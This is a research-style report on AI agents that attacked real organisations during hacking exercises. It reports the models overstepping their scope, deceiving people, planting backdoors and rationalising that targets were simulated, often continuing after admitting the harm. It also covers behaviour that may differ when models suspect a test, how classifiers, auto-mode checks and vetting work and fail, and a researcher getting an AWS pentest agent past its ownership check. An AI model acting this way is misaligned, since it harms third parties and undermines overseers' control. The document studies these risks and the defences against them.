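In AISI's assessment of the arguments, Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. About 90% of Mythos 5's answers treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, found in the maintainer's project, as a sign that the maintainer was a planted target. Many human programmers use such files. About a third of the answers used the circular argument that an exercise must have a reliable solution, so the person the model was attacking must be part of the exercise.

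Every invalid reason pointed towards the maintainer being simulated, whereas a careless but unbiased reasoner should make mistakes in both directions. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. However, the researchers built their list from errors they had noticed, and they may have missed bad arguments for the correct conclusion, that the maintainer was real, because those are harder to spot.

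The model's answers also got worse as the attack went on, even though the summary contained all 16 clarifications. The model said more often that the maintainer was simulated and gave more invalid reasons for this. Järviniemi and colleagues had Opus 5 review what the model had observed in the meantime. In 18 of 25 runs, Opus 5 judged that the new evidence pointed against any connection between the maintainer and the exercise, and it found evidence for a connection in only one run.

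Given these results, biased reasoning is the better explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour, though the false briefing probably started the bias. The case is weaker for the research model. It tested its surroundings at length, and every time Anthropic later asked whether it had been biased, it at least partly admitted that it had.

But the research model's concessions did not reliably change its behaviour. Anthropic asked it whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no 225 times out of 300, then continued the task in 210 of those cases, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

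### Looking inside the models

Anthropic used two interpretability tools to find the weak signs of unspoken doubt in Mythos 5. A natural language autoencoder turns a model's internal activity into a written description. The template lens measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly referred to its environment as simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description suggested that the environment was real, and nothing in the surrounding text explained why. The template lens found words of uncertainty such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

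These effects are small, and the template lens scores single words without context. Mythos 5's answers to questions are even less conclusive. Of 2,430 answers in which it called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, only 103 (4%) produced a consistent sign of rationalisation.

Even in those 103 cases, a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text, because the model was writing an argument for why it could continue.

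### Recklessness

An agent can also be reckless without believing its target is fake, as Opus 4.7 was. The evidence of recklessness in Mythos 5 is weaker. In five places, it responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way, but it was not considering a harmful action in any of them.

AISI found similar behaviour in several models. Järviniemi and colleagues put seven models in Mythos 5's position and compared what they did with what they said when asked. Six frequently attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that the attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack.

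The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Many models also seem never to have considered the matter while working. They reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

An independent monitor might therefore prevent some attacks by questioning the agent, provided the monitor can act on the answer. Leaving the decision to the agent would be less safe, because models often answered correctly and then carried on.

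More training on respecting boundaries may also help. Anthropic compared the final version of Mythos 5 with a version that had received more of this training. It ran each version through 60 simulations and scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The final version averaged about 4.1 and the version with more boundary training about 2.8. Both had started from a version that averaged about 5.2.

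Training can also make an agent less likely to stop. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, none of the production models that Anthropic tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that rewarding a model for getting results by any means makes it more willing to cross boundaries later, though it does not show that such rewards caused the real incidents.

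### Starting from the beginning

Because resampling starts in the middle of an incident, Anthropic also built simulated exercises that a model could play from the start. Each was a faulty CTF whose only solution lay outside its scope. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious such as a backdoored package, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

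This is an improvement on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions less often, in 21% and 22% of runs. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%. Older models may have lacked the skill to get as far, so their lower rates don't necessarily show better judgement.

These rates probably overstate how often a model would do such things in a fixed exercise, because the AI auditor that ran the simulation was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Language models also did the grading, and nobody knows how often real users give agents impossible tasks with unclear limits.

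The models may also have been right that they were in a simulation. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it appeared to regard the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. If the auditor's invented messages revealed the simulation, the models' conclusion was sound, and the result is weak evidence of what they would do to a real company.

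Järviniemi and colleagues ran a larger test, also entirely simulated, with 100 scenarios. Each gave the model a hacking exercise with a named target and a history of failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, a narrower measure than Anthropic's.

| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
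|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% |

Both tests put Mythos 5 well above every other model, but their results differ on how safe its successors are. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Opus 4.8, for instance, created a false identity in 27% of AISI's runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8%. It also ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have gone further with more room.

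A low attack rate can have different causes. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 held back mostly because they reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5, whose rate was also zero or close to it, mostly cited practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 in the runs where it failed to attack. A more capable model that held back for the same reasons as GPT-5.5 might get past those obstacles, and the rising rates in GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are consistent with this.

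### Are the later models better?

Anthropic also replayed the original incidents with its newer models, starting just before each harmful step. In the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 stopped every time and Mythos 5.1 stopped about 85% of the time, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. In the Opus 4.7 incident, Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 82% of reruns and Opus 5 in roughly half.

Results from the research model's session were less consistent. At the point where that model began attacking neighbouring systems, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time, but Opus 5 almost never did. At the later point where the research model had recognised a real company and stopped, even Mythos 5.1 stopped within ten actions in only about 14% of reruns. The newer models were continuing a session another model had started, which may have changed their behaviour. Still, a model can evidently do well in one incident and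 badly in a similar one.

It is also hard to tell whether the newer Anthropic models have better judgement or are better at detecting tests. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included a suggestion that AISI might be testing its alignment. The proportion was much higher for the newer models, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot rule this out as the reason for the lower attack rates. A model might behave well because a task looks like a test, even if it would not otherwise.

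A different suspicion, that the environment is fake, could make a model behave worse than it would in reality. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. If it attacked because it had correctly noticed that nobody could be hurt, its 32% rate may overstate how often it would attack in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of a problem, because the July incidents showed that models can wrongly reach the same conclusion on the real internet.

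## Can developers tell a tester from an attacker?

Developers rely partly on the model's own judgment, but they also run separate checks on what happens in a session, and they relax some of those checks for customers whose identity and work they have reviewed. The checks stop a lot of offensive work, and the reviews probably keep many attackers out. But neither a session nor a customer's file usually contains proof that a target's owner has agreed to a test.

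### Cyber classifiers

A cyber classifier is an automated filter, separate from the model, that detects and blocks offensive use. According to a summary by the security vendor NeuralTrust, OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 first runs a fast classifier on every conversation to detect content about hacking or biology. If it detects any, a second model, which OpenAI trained to apply its safety policy, determines whether to block the response. Other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes, and can pause the output for a further check on whether it should continue.

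Anthropic's classifiers can end a session after a single flagged turn. They were switched off during the CTF evaluations in which Claude attacked real organisations, so Anthropic later ran three versions of them on the records of its three main incidents. All three versions triggered on the instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens of each record. The sessions lasted at least ten hours, so a block at that point would have come long before any real system was in danger.

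Anthropic thinks the classifiers triggered because the instructions described an offensive CTF. The attacker got help from Gemini by claiming to be in a CTF, but the same claim would have been counterproductive here. The description in this test was true, though, and nothing had gone wrong at that stage. The test therefore shows that the filter stops offensive work early, but not that it can distinguish authorised testers from attackers.

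Anthropic also had the classifiers score the model's actions without the instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each record. If the flags were independent, an agent would have less than a 1% chance of getting through ten turns without one (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006). In practice the flags probably cluster, but an attack involving hundreds of actions would still very likely trigger one.

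This is encouraging for cases like the GTG-1002 campaign, where the operators hid their purpose by splitting the work into small tasks. A classifier that reacts to the actions themselves can work without information about the wider plan. But many of the flagged turns came before the models had reached the public internet, so the classifiers were also flagging legitimate attacks on practice machines.

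Anthropic concludes that this kind of attack would be very difficult to carry out with its current classifiers in place. But nobody in the recorded sessions was trying to avoid a classifier, so the test doesn't measure how well the classifiers would work against someone who was. OpenAI's retrospective testing similarly suggested that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

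### Checks on individual actions

Another Claude Code safeguard, auto mode, checks an agent's actions one at a time. Before the agent runs a command that the user's rules don't already allow, a classifier compares it with rules about what to block. If the classifier denies the action, the agent learns why and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the software asks the user whether to approve the action.

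Auto mode is meant to stop an agent from taking harmful actions its user didn't intend. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, auto-review, which checks actions that need elevated permissions and can block those with a significant risk of destructive behaviour. OpenAI strongly encourages its vetted security customers to use auto-review but doesn't require it.

Anthropic tested auto mode on the same three incidents. Auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic also ran a small number of tests in which the models continued after a denial, because what an agent does next matters as much as how often it is denied.

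After a block, Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Its changes were fairly simple, and Anthropic believes auto mode would have stopped it overall. Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone after a block, although it kept gathering information. The research model rarely resumed its attack once blocked, but the check let through so many of its actions that the harm might still have happened.

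The 7% figure probably arose because the research model's session looked unusually like an ordinary CTF, and Anthropic had told the check not to block intended CTF activity. That instruction makes sense for a product that honest players use, but it requires the check to decide whether a machine belongs to the exercise, which the research model had got wrong. A model's stated belief that it is in a simulation can also sway a monitor that reads the model's reasoning.

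Since the incidents, Anthropic has built monitors that halt its own evaluations and training runs when a model probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It found that these monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. Monitoring its own tests is easier than monitoring a customer's penetration test, because Anthropic knows which machines belong to its own tests and has no list of those that belong to a customer's.

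Auto mode is also of limited use against a user who wants the attack to succeed. A warning after three denials may help an honest user realise that the agent has strayed, but an attacker can approve the action.

### Vetted access at OpenAI

A filter strict enough to stop attackers will also interrupt penetration testers, so developers have created programmes that relax it for approved customers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced its programme in February. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak, and Anthropic runs a similar one called the Cyber Verification Program. By late 2026, both programmes had separate tiers for defensive and offensive work.

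| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, code review |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, red teaming, developing exploits |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, red teaming, developing exploits |
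| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

OpenAI's Red access tier allows far more than its Blue tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards. Blue access removed the separate filters, but the model itself still refused most requests, and the rate rose only to 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work and available through Red, completed 95%. For this kind of work, almost all of the protection against misuse comes from controlling who gets Red access.

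OpenAI is more cautious with its newest models. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Blue customers can use Astra only with standard safeguards. Even organisations that already have Red access need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model released in November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of customers because it feared misuse.

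To get Blue access, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and the work they want to do. OpenAI also considers the risks and whether the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Individuals can't apply for Red.

Approval doesn't remove every safeguard, and customers in both tiers may still see some refusals. OpenAI forbids everyone from compromising a system without permission or exceeding the permission they have. Customers may use Daybreak on other people's systems only with explicit authorisation, and they may not share their access with outsiders.

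OpenAI says it enforces these limits through identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and legal attestations. It monitors all outside use of Astra in which the model runs tools, looking for misaligned behaviour. It has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

### Vetted access at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists more detailed evidence requirements than OpenAI publishes. Individuals must show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes their security work, and organisations must also attest that they have certain security controls.

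An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must name its leader and show that its organisation has a serious security programme, for example through a recognised certificate or a bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must also give evidence of its skill, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report.

An established testing firm can qualify with one credential, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. It must also provide evidence of recent work, which can be a redacted contract, a test report or a client reference.

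Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test the relevant types of critical system and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access.

Anthropic can still turn down a respectable organisation. It said in an October version of the programme's rules that it considers whether someone could divert the capabilities to another use or compel the customer to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

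Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system to make it unavailable), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bans requests in which the user states a malicious intent. That rule doesn't cover an attacker who claims to be running an authorised test, because the stated purpose is legitimate.

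Anthropic normally keeps data from customers in the programme so that it can investigate misuse. By default, it also requires human review of automated safety warnings. Some organisations with an existing exemption can use the programme for internal work without data retention. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### What approval does not show

Neither company's published requirements include proof of permission to attack a particular target. Anthropic comes closest by requiring in-house and government red teams that apply for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But teams give this general assurance when they apply, so it may cover tests that nobody has planned yet. A small firm can submit a contract, which shows that a client once hired it but not that the owner of its next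 target has agreed to be tested.

Suppose an approved testing firm takes on a client who claims to own a booking website that actually belongs to a competitor. The firm is genuine and qualified, and it intends to keep its promises to the developer, but the competitor hasn't agreed to the test. The firm might discover the lie through its own checks, but the agent can't tell from the firm's approved status whose website it is about to attack.

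Both developers make some technical checks on customers. Applicants who use Claude through a cloud provider must link their account in a way that shows they administer it. OpenAI accepts direct requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list. These checks help establish where a request comes from, but unlike the domain checks in some testing products, they don't show whether the customer controls the target system.

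OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that wider access will require more confidence in who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check can help a lot in establishing who the user is, but much less with the other two.

In one example from the same announcement, a user asks for an attack on a live system at a placeholder address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access offers to help check systems the user owns instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the more permissive model, builds a tool for the attack and tries it on a local test service. Nothing in the example shows who controls the address. This is only a demonstration, but the customer's approved status is enough for the model to proceed without asking about the target.

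Vetting a customer also doesn't show how well their agent will behave. An honest tester may give an agent a genuine task and a correct scope, and the agent may still stray outside that scope. This happened to most of the testers who used an agent in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. Relaxing the classifiers for such a tester removes one of the safeguards that would have stopped the accidental attacks in Anthropic's evaluations.

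OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry more risk from misalignment as well as misuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained its newest security model to stay within the scope researchers set. OpenAI also advises Daybreak customers to isolate their test environments, specify which systems are authorised and use software permissions to enforce those limits.

An enforced list could have blocked the connection to the real company in the Opus 4.7 incident, regardless of the model's reasoning. But the customer writes the list, so although it can help a careful customer protect strangers, a dishonest customer can add a stranger's system to it.

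### Why developers still vet customers

Vetting customers can be worthwhile even without proof of authorisation for every target. An attacker who has to provide an identity document or a company's registration details takes a greater risk than one who opens an anonymous account, and the main benefit of vetting may be that this deters many attackers from applying. If the developer later detects misuse, it knows whom to investigate, and a banned customer can't return as easily under a new email address.

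Vetting also lets a developer keep stricter filters for everyone else. Without it, a developer would have to apply the same filters to a hospital's security team and an anonymous stranger. A separate route for approved customers should reduce the high refusal rates that Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes, even if the model still refuses some of their requests.

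The defensive benefits are considerable. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. An attacker could have combined them to corrupt memory and escape one of the software's protective barriers. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix. The model also found more than 400 vulnerabilities in a popular operating system's core that could give an intruder greater control of a computer.

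Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said that in under a day the model had finished some work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. This praise comes from a customer OpenAI chose to quote, but the Chrome flaws are a concrete example of what defenders can gain. They also show why OpenAI is reluctant to give everyone the same access.

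### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

An attacker who takes over an approved account gets its reduced safeguards without going through the review, so both companies require stronger account security. OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key, which makes it much harder to get in with a stolen password. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026. An API key is a secret code that lets software use an account, so anyone who copies one may be able to use the account too.

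For Red Team Access, Anthropic also requires company-controlled devices and restrictions on outgoing network connections. These measures should prevent many thefts, but a thief who got into a penetration-testing firm's account might be hard to spot, because the firm's normal work includes scanning unfamiliar systems and trying to break into them, which would look suspicious from most customers.

A dishonest employee at an approved organisation could misuse its access without stealing anything. Anthropic requires organisations in its two higher tiers, Red Team and Specialized Access, to carry out background checks, and only members of the team named in the application can use those tiers. Defense Access is looser, with no default limit on the number of users, and on Team plans it automatically covers everyone in the organisation. Anthropic verifies the organisation and the applicant, so many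 of the people who receive access may never have had their own identity checked.

Background checks can also miss dishonest applicants who have no record of wrongdoing. One student in the espionage group that Anthropic investigated had interned at a security company, and someone with that background might look like a promising recruit. Much of the evidence that developers accept, including certifications and credit for finding vulnerabilities, mainly shows skill. Skilled applicants are more likely to be real professionals, but dishonest ones can also do more damage.

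### Independent researchers

Rules that favour established organisations exclude some honest people. An independent penetration tester can apply for Blue or Defense Access but not for the offensive tiers, even if they are skilled and have a client's written permission. Registering a company may not help, since a small firm without a recognised credential needs at least two certified testers before Anthropic will consider it for Red Team Access.

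O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, is particularly concerned about open-source maintainers, who lack corporate security budgets even though large companies often depend on their work. O'Shei accepts that restricting access is practical and gives some defenders a head start, but argues that it leaves independent maintainers exposed to automated tools for finding flaws in their code.

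The programmes don't exclude these people entirely. Anthropic invites individual researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters to apply for Defense Access. It also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The credits go to organisations that help maintainers, so a volunteer may benefit without direct access to the strongest model.

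Anthropic's announcement also describes a way to share a model's abilities without giving users full control of it. A company can build a product that runs Mythos 5 in the background and returns only a security alert or a suggested patch. The user can't redirect the model to write an attack. This could help many defenders who don't qualify for the offensive tiers, but it can't replace a penetration test, in which the tester must choose a target and respond to what happens.

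### Open-weight models

None of these programmes applies to an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. That person decides whether to use a classifier or an approval check, and the developer has no account to suspend. Defenders also benefit from this freedom, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its break-in.

The value of vetting therefore depends partly on how much better the restricted models are than open-weight ones. Attackers who can do the job with an open-weight model have no reason to apply for access or to deceive a company about their work, so vetting hinders only those who need abilities that the restricted models alone have. As open-weight models improve, it will hinder fewer attackers.

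Anthropic and OpenAI both describe early access as a way to help defenders use limited time. Anthropic says it started Project Glasswing, its first programme for sharing Mythos-class models, so that defenders could fix vulnerabilities before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. O'Shei also expects equivalent models to become widely accessible, and worries that by then companies with approved access will have fixed their own systems while much of the software they depend on remains vulnerable.

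## What can proof of target ownership prevent?

Some testing products verify target ownership by requiring the customer, before the agent starts, to make a small change to the target that an outsider normally couldn't make. The model's judgement plays no part in this check, so someone who invents a CTF or a consenting owner can't pass it by convincing the model. But the check only constrains people who use a product that has it, and it proves only that the customer can make the change, not that they own the target.

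### How AWS checks a target

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells AWS Security Agent, an AI agent that runs penetration tests on web applications. AWS (2026) released it for general use in March. The agent can test systems hosted on AWS, on other companies' clouds or on customers' own premises, so AWS can't rely on its customer records alone to establish who owns a target.

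According to AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*, its penetration-testing agent tests only domains that the customer has verified. A domain is a name, such as example.com, that the internet's directory, the Domain Name System (DNS), translates into a server's address. AWS gives the customer a token, a unique string of characters, to add to the domain's DNS records or put in a file at a set location on the web server. If AWS finds the right token there, the test can go ahead.

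A draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, describes such a token as a challenge containing an unguessable value. Because nobody could guess the value, finding it in the right place shows that someone put it there after AWS issued it.

Once a customer has verified a public domain in either way, the agent may also test its subdomains without further proof. For instance, verifying example.com also covers billing.example.com.

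AWS verifies targets on a private network differently. The customer connects the agent to a virtual private cloud, an isolated network inside AWS, and AWS confirms that the target's domain name resolves to an address in a range reserved for private use. The customer has to verify each full domain name, and AWS may check it again when a test begins.

Customers who have permission but can't complete any of these checks can ask AWS to verify the target manually. They have to explain their business reason and why they are authorised to test it.

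Other vendors use much the same method. Aikido, which also sells automated penetration tests, lets customers verify a domain by adding a DNS record or uploading a file. Its *Domain Verification* treats success as confirmation that the customer owns the domain and is "authorized to pentest the application". It is usually reasonable to conclude that the customer owns the domain, but a token isn't enough to show that they are authorised to test the application.

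### A shop on rented servers

Suppose a company called Fenwick Pottery sells plates at fenwick.example. The shop runs on a server that Fenwick rents from a hosting company, and customers pay through an outside payment service. Another outside company runs the help desk at help.fenwick.example. Fenwick keeps its stock records on a private network. A developer at Fenwick adds AWS's token to the domain's DNS records. AWS finds the token, and the shop becomes a permitted target.

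| System | Who runs it | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Fenwick, on the hosting company's server | Test it |
| Help desk | Help-desk company | Test it, because it is on a subdomain |
| Payment page | Payment service | Use it normally, if Fenwick lists it as a service the shop needs |
| Stock records | Fenwick | Nothing, until Fenwick verifies the full private name |

The token shows that someone who could edit Fenwick's DNS records took part in setting up the test, which is strong evidence that the request does not come from a stranger. A competitor who falsely claimed to have Fenwick's permission to test the shop would fail the check, however convincing the story.

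Control of the DNS is weaker evidence that Fenwick itself agreed to the test. In a small company, the person with the DNS password may be an outside web designer or someone who left last year. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires consent from someone entitled to give it, and having the password doesn't make a person entitled.

A DNS record also shows control of a name, not of the machine the name leads to. A file on the web server is somewhat better evidence about the machine, because whoever put it there could publish to that server, but AWS accepts either. Even if Fenwick passed the file check, the hosting company would still own the server and might run other customers' websites on it.

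The hosting company's consent is therefore a separate matter. Many hosts let customers test what they rent, within published limits, but Fenwick has to find out whether its host does. AWS makes the customer responsible for having authorisation to test every system the test may affect.

The help desk is a harder problem because it is on a subdomain, so it is covered automatically. Fenwick controls the name help.fenwick.example, but the help-desk company wrote the software and may serve hundreds of other clients from the same servers. Fenwick can tell AWS that the address is out of scope, but someone has to think to do it, and the person setting up the test may not know that an outside company runs the help desk.

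A narrower default would help. Akamai's *Validation scope* describes three options for customers proving control of a domain: a single name, all names one level below it, or the whole domain. Akamai delivers websites for other companies rather than checking targets for an attack, but the same choice would suit a testing product. According to the IETF draft, it is crucial that both sides understand which of these a check covers. If Fenwick had verified only its shop's domain name, the help desk would have stayed out of the test unless someone added it.

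The agent needs the payment service to complete a purchase, but Fenwick has no right to authorise attacks on it. AWS's *Enable penetration test* lets customers list outside services that the agent may use but not test. The network has to allow requests to these services, and a filter that checks only the address can't tell a normal payment from an attack on the payment service. Some other control, such as the agent's instructions, has to keep the agent from attacking it.

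### What the agent may do, and for how long

The token contains no rules about the test. Fenwick may want the agent to leave real orders alone, and not to access customers' personal data or test the shop in December. In a conventional test, the written plan and rules of engagement would cover all this.

AWS lets customers choose which kinds of weakness its testing agent looks for and list addresses it should avoid. AWS also instructs the agent to prove flaws in ways that do little damage, such as reading a database's version number instead of deleting a table, and limits how quickly it can send requests. AWS still recommends testing a pre-production copy, because the agent could have unintended effects on a live application.

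Fenwick's proof of control is complete before anyone knows which actions the agent will take, because the agent develops its plan while exploring the target. Nobody can review that plan beforehand, but the customer can follow the logs and stop the test at any point. Most tests finish within 16 hours.

Permission can also become outdated. Suppose Fenwick verifies its domain in March, then stops renting an old server in June. The hosting company gives that server's address to a dentist, but Fenwick forgets to delete the DNS record that points to it. Fenwick still controls the name and could place a token in its DNS records, but an agent that tested the name would be testing the dentist's website.

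If Fenwick sold the domain instead, its earlier proof would not show what the new owner wants. Finding the old token still in place wouldn't show that Fenwick still controlled the domain either. The IETF draft warns that a domain's new owner may have copied a token that someone had already disclosed. A later check therefore needs a new token to show that the same customer is still in control.

An ownership check made just before a test is better evidence than one made months earlier. But a server can also move during a 16-hour test, so it would be safer for the product to keep checking while the agent works.

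### Fan's finding

The researcher Richard Fan got AWS Security Agent to test websites he did not control, despite the ownership check, according to IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026). The security newsletter tl;dr sec's *Sandboxing AI Agents, Trivy Compromised, Pentesting AWS' AI Pentester* reported in March that Fan had found five flaws and described four, leaving out the fifth because it "isn't fixed yet". This implies that AWS had fixed the ownership flaw by then, but neither account includes a statement from AWS.

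Fan also found that the agent sometimes used more aggressive methods than it needed to confirm a weakness, so AWS's instruction to use low-impact methods evidently didn't always work. If the ownership check failed, a stranger could therefore suffer some of the damage that AWS had tried to prevent in authorised tests.

Fan concluded that website owners can do little to defend themselves against unauthorised tests of this kind and depend heavily on the vendor's safeguards. That seems right about the ownership check. A vendor tests whether its customer can make a change to the target, and the real owner isn't involved unless they are the customer. If the check wrongly succeeds, the owner may first learn of the test from its traffic.

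AWS also monitors attempts to reach addresses outside the target, and if it detects abuse, it ends every test running in that customer's account. This could limit the harm when the ownership check fails to stop an unauthorised test, provided that AWS can tell that the test is unauthorised.

### Limiting where the agent can go

Verification happens before the test, but the agent chooses its actions during it. An agent may start with a correctly verified website, follow a link to a business partner's site, and decide that the partner is part of the same company. If the agent alone decides what is in scope, the token does not protect the partner.

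The ScopeBench results and the incidents of 2026 are good reasons not to leave that decision to the agent. A separate network control can block the connection regardless of the model's conclusion.

AWS uses a control of this kind. Its network blocks requests to any address outside the verified target and the list of services the application needs. Classmethod's *[小ネタ] AWS Security Agent で Cognito 認証を突破する*, a Japanese technical article, describes a test that failed with a network error, apparently because the user had not put the application's login service on the list. The block applied even though the agent had a good reason to contact that service. This was inconvenient for the user, but a useful limit has to apply in such cases.

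The control has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. An agent often has extensive powers over the machine it runs on, and a target list stored there would offer little protection if the agent could edit it. Fan ran commands inside the AWS agent's environment and gained deeper access than AWS intended. IANS's advisers recommend restricting an agent's privileges and outgoing connections, placing these controls outside the model, and having an emergency way to shut the agent down.

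Developers can use general tools to do this. OpenShell, from the chip company Nvidia, runs coding agents in an isolated environment and restricts their outgoing connections. It can limit them by address, type of request and part of a website. IronCurtain, by the security engineer Niels Provos, sends all of an agent's actions through a single checkpoint. The user writes rules in plain English, and the software translates them into fixed rules that it can enforce without relying on a model's judgement.

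Someone also has to confirm that the isolation works. tl;dr sec describes another AWS product's test environment, which was supposed to offer "complete isolation with no external access" but let some outside traffic through. AWS told the researcher that it would change the description but leave the product as it was. A customer who relied on the original description would have had weaker isolation than they thought, much as Anthropic did when its evaluation machines unexpectedly had internet access.

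Limiting the agent's network access is also complicated because Fenwick's permission covers a domain name, but the agent connects to a numerical address. Several websites can share one address, and the address behind a name can change. IANS recommends reconfirming ownership before every target and action, and stopping the agent if the domain's records change or a website redirects it elsewhere.

Even a correct filter controls only the connections it can detect. If the target is behind a proxy, the filter may approve the connection to the proxy without detecting where the request ends up. Someone who manages the proxy has to establish which systems receive the requests it forwards, and neither the token nor the permitted list shows this.

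### A standard for automated testing

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, tried to turn these ideas into requirements in the first version of its *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard*, published in April 2026. The standard requires products to check that each action is in scope before taking it, and to use controls outside the model to enforce a list of permitted actions. Products must also detect and reject claims of authority, which would include many false claims that an attack is a security test.

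These requirements belong to the first of three tiers. The second adds a requirement to refresh and revalidate the scope, which would give a product a chance to notice that Fenwick's old server now belonged to the dentist. Astra's *OWASP APTS*, a guide from a penetration-testing company, describes the aim as enforcing the boundary "at runtime, not just at configuration".

The standard's effect will depend on who checks the products. OWASP's *APTS* lists 173 requirements, 72 of them in the first tier, but says it has no certification body and requires no outside audit, so vendors can assess themselves. The standard is also very new, and a vendor's claim of compliance may at first show little more than that the vendor has read the requirements and believes its product meets them.

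### Attackers who use a hosted service

Proof of target ownership is most effective in a hosted testing service, where the agent runs on the vendor's own machines. The vendor can refuse to start a test without verification and can control the agent's connections throughout.

Requiring proof of target ownership would prevent some attacks that vetting customers does not. If a client falsely told an approved testing firm that it owned a competitor's website, the firm would have to ask the client to place a token on the site. The client couldn't do this, so the test would not start.

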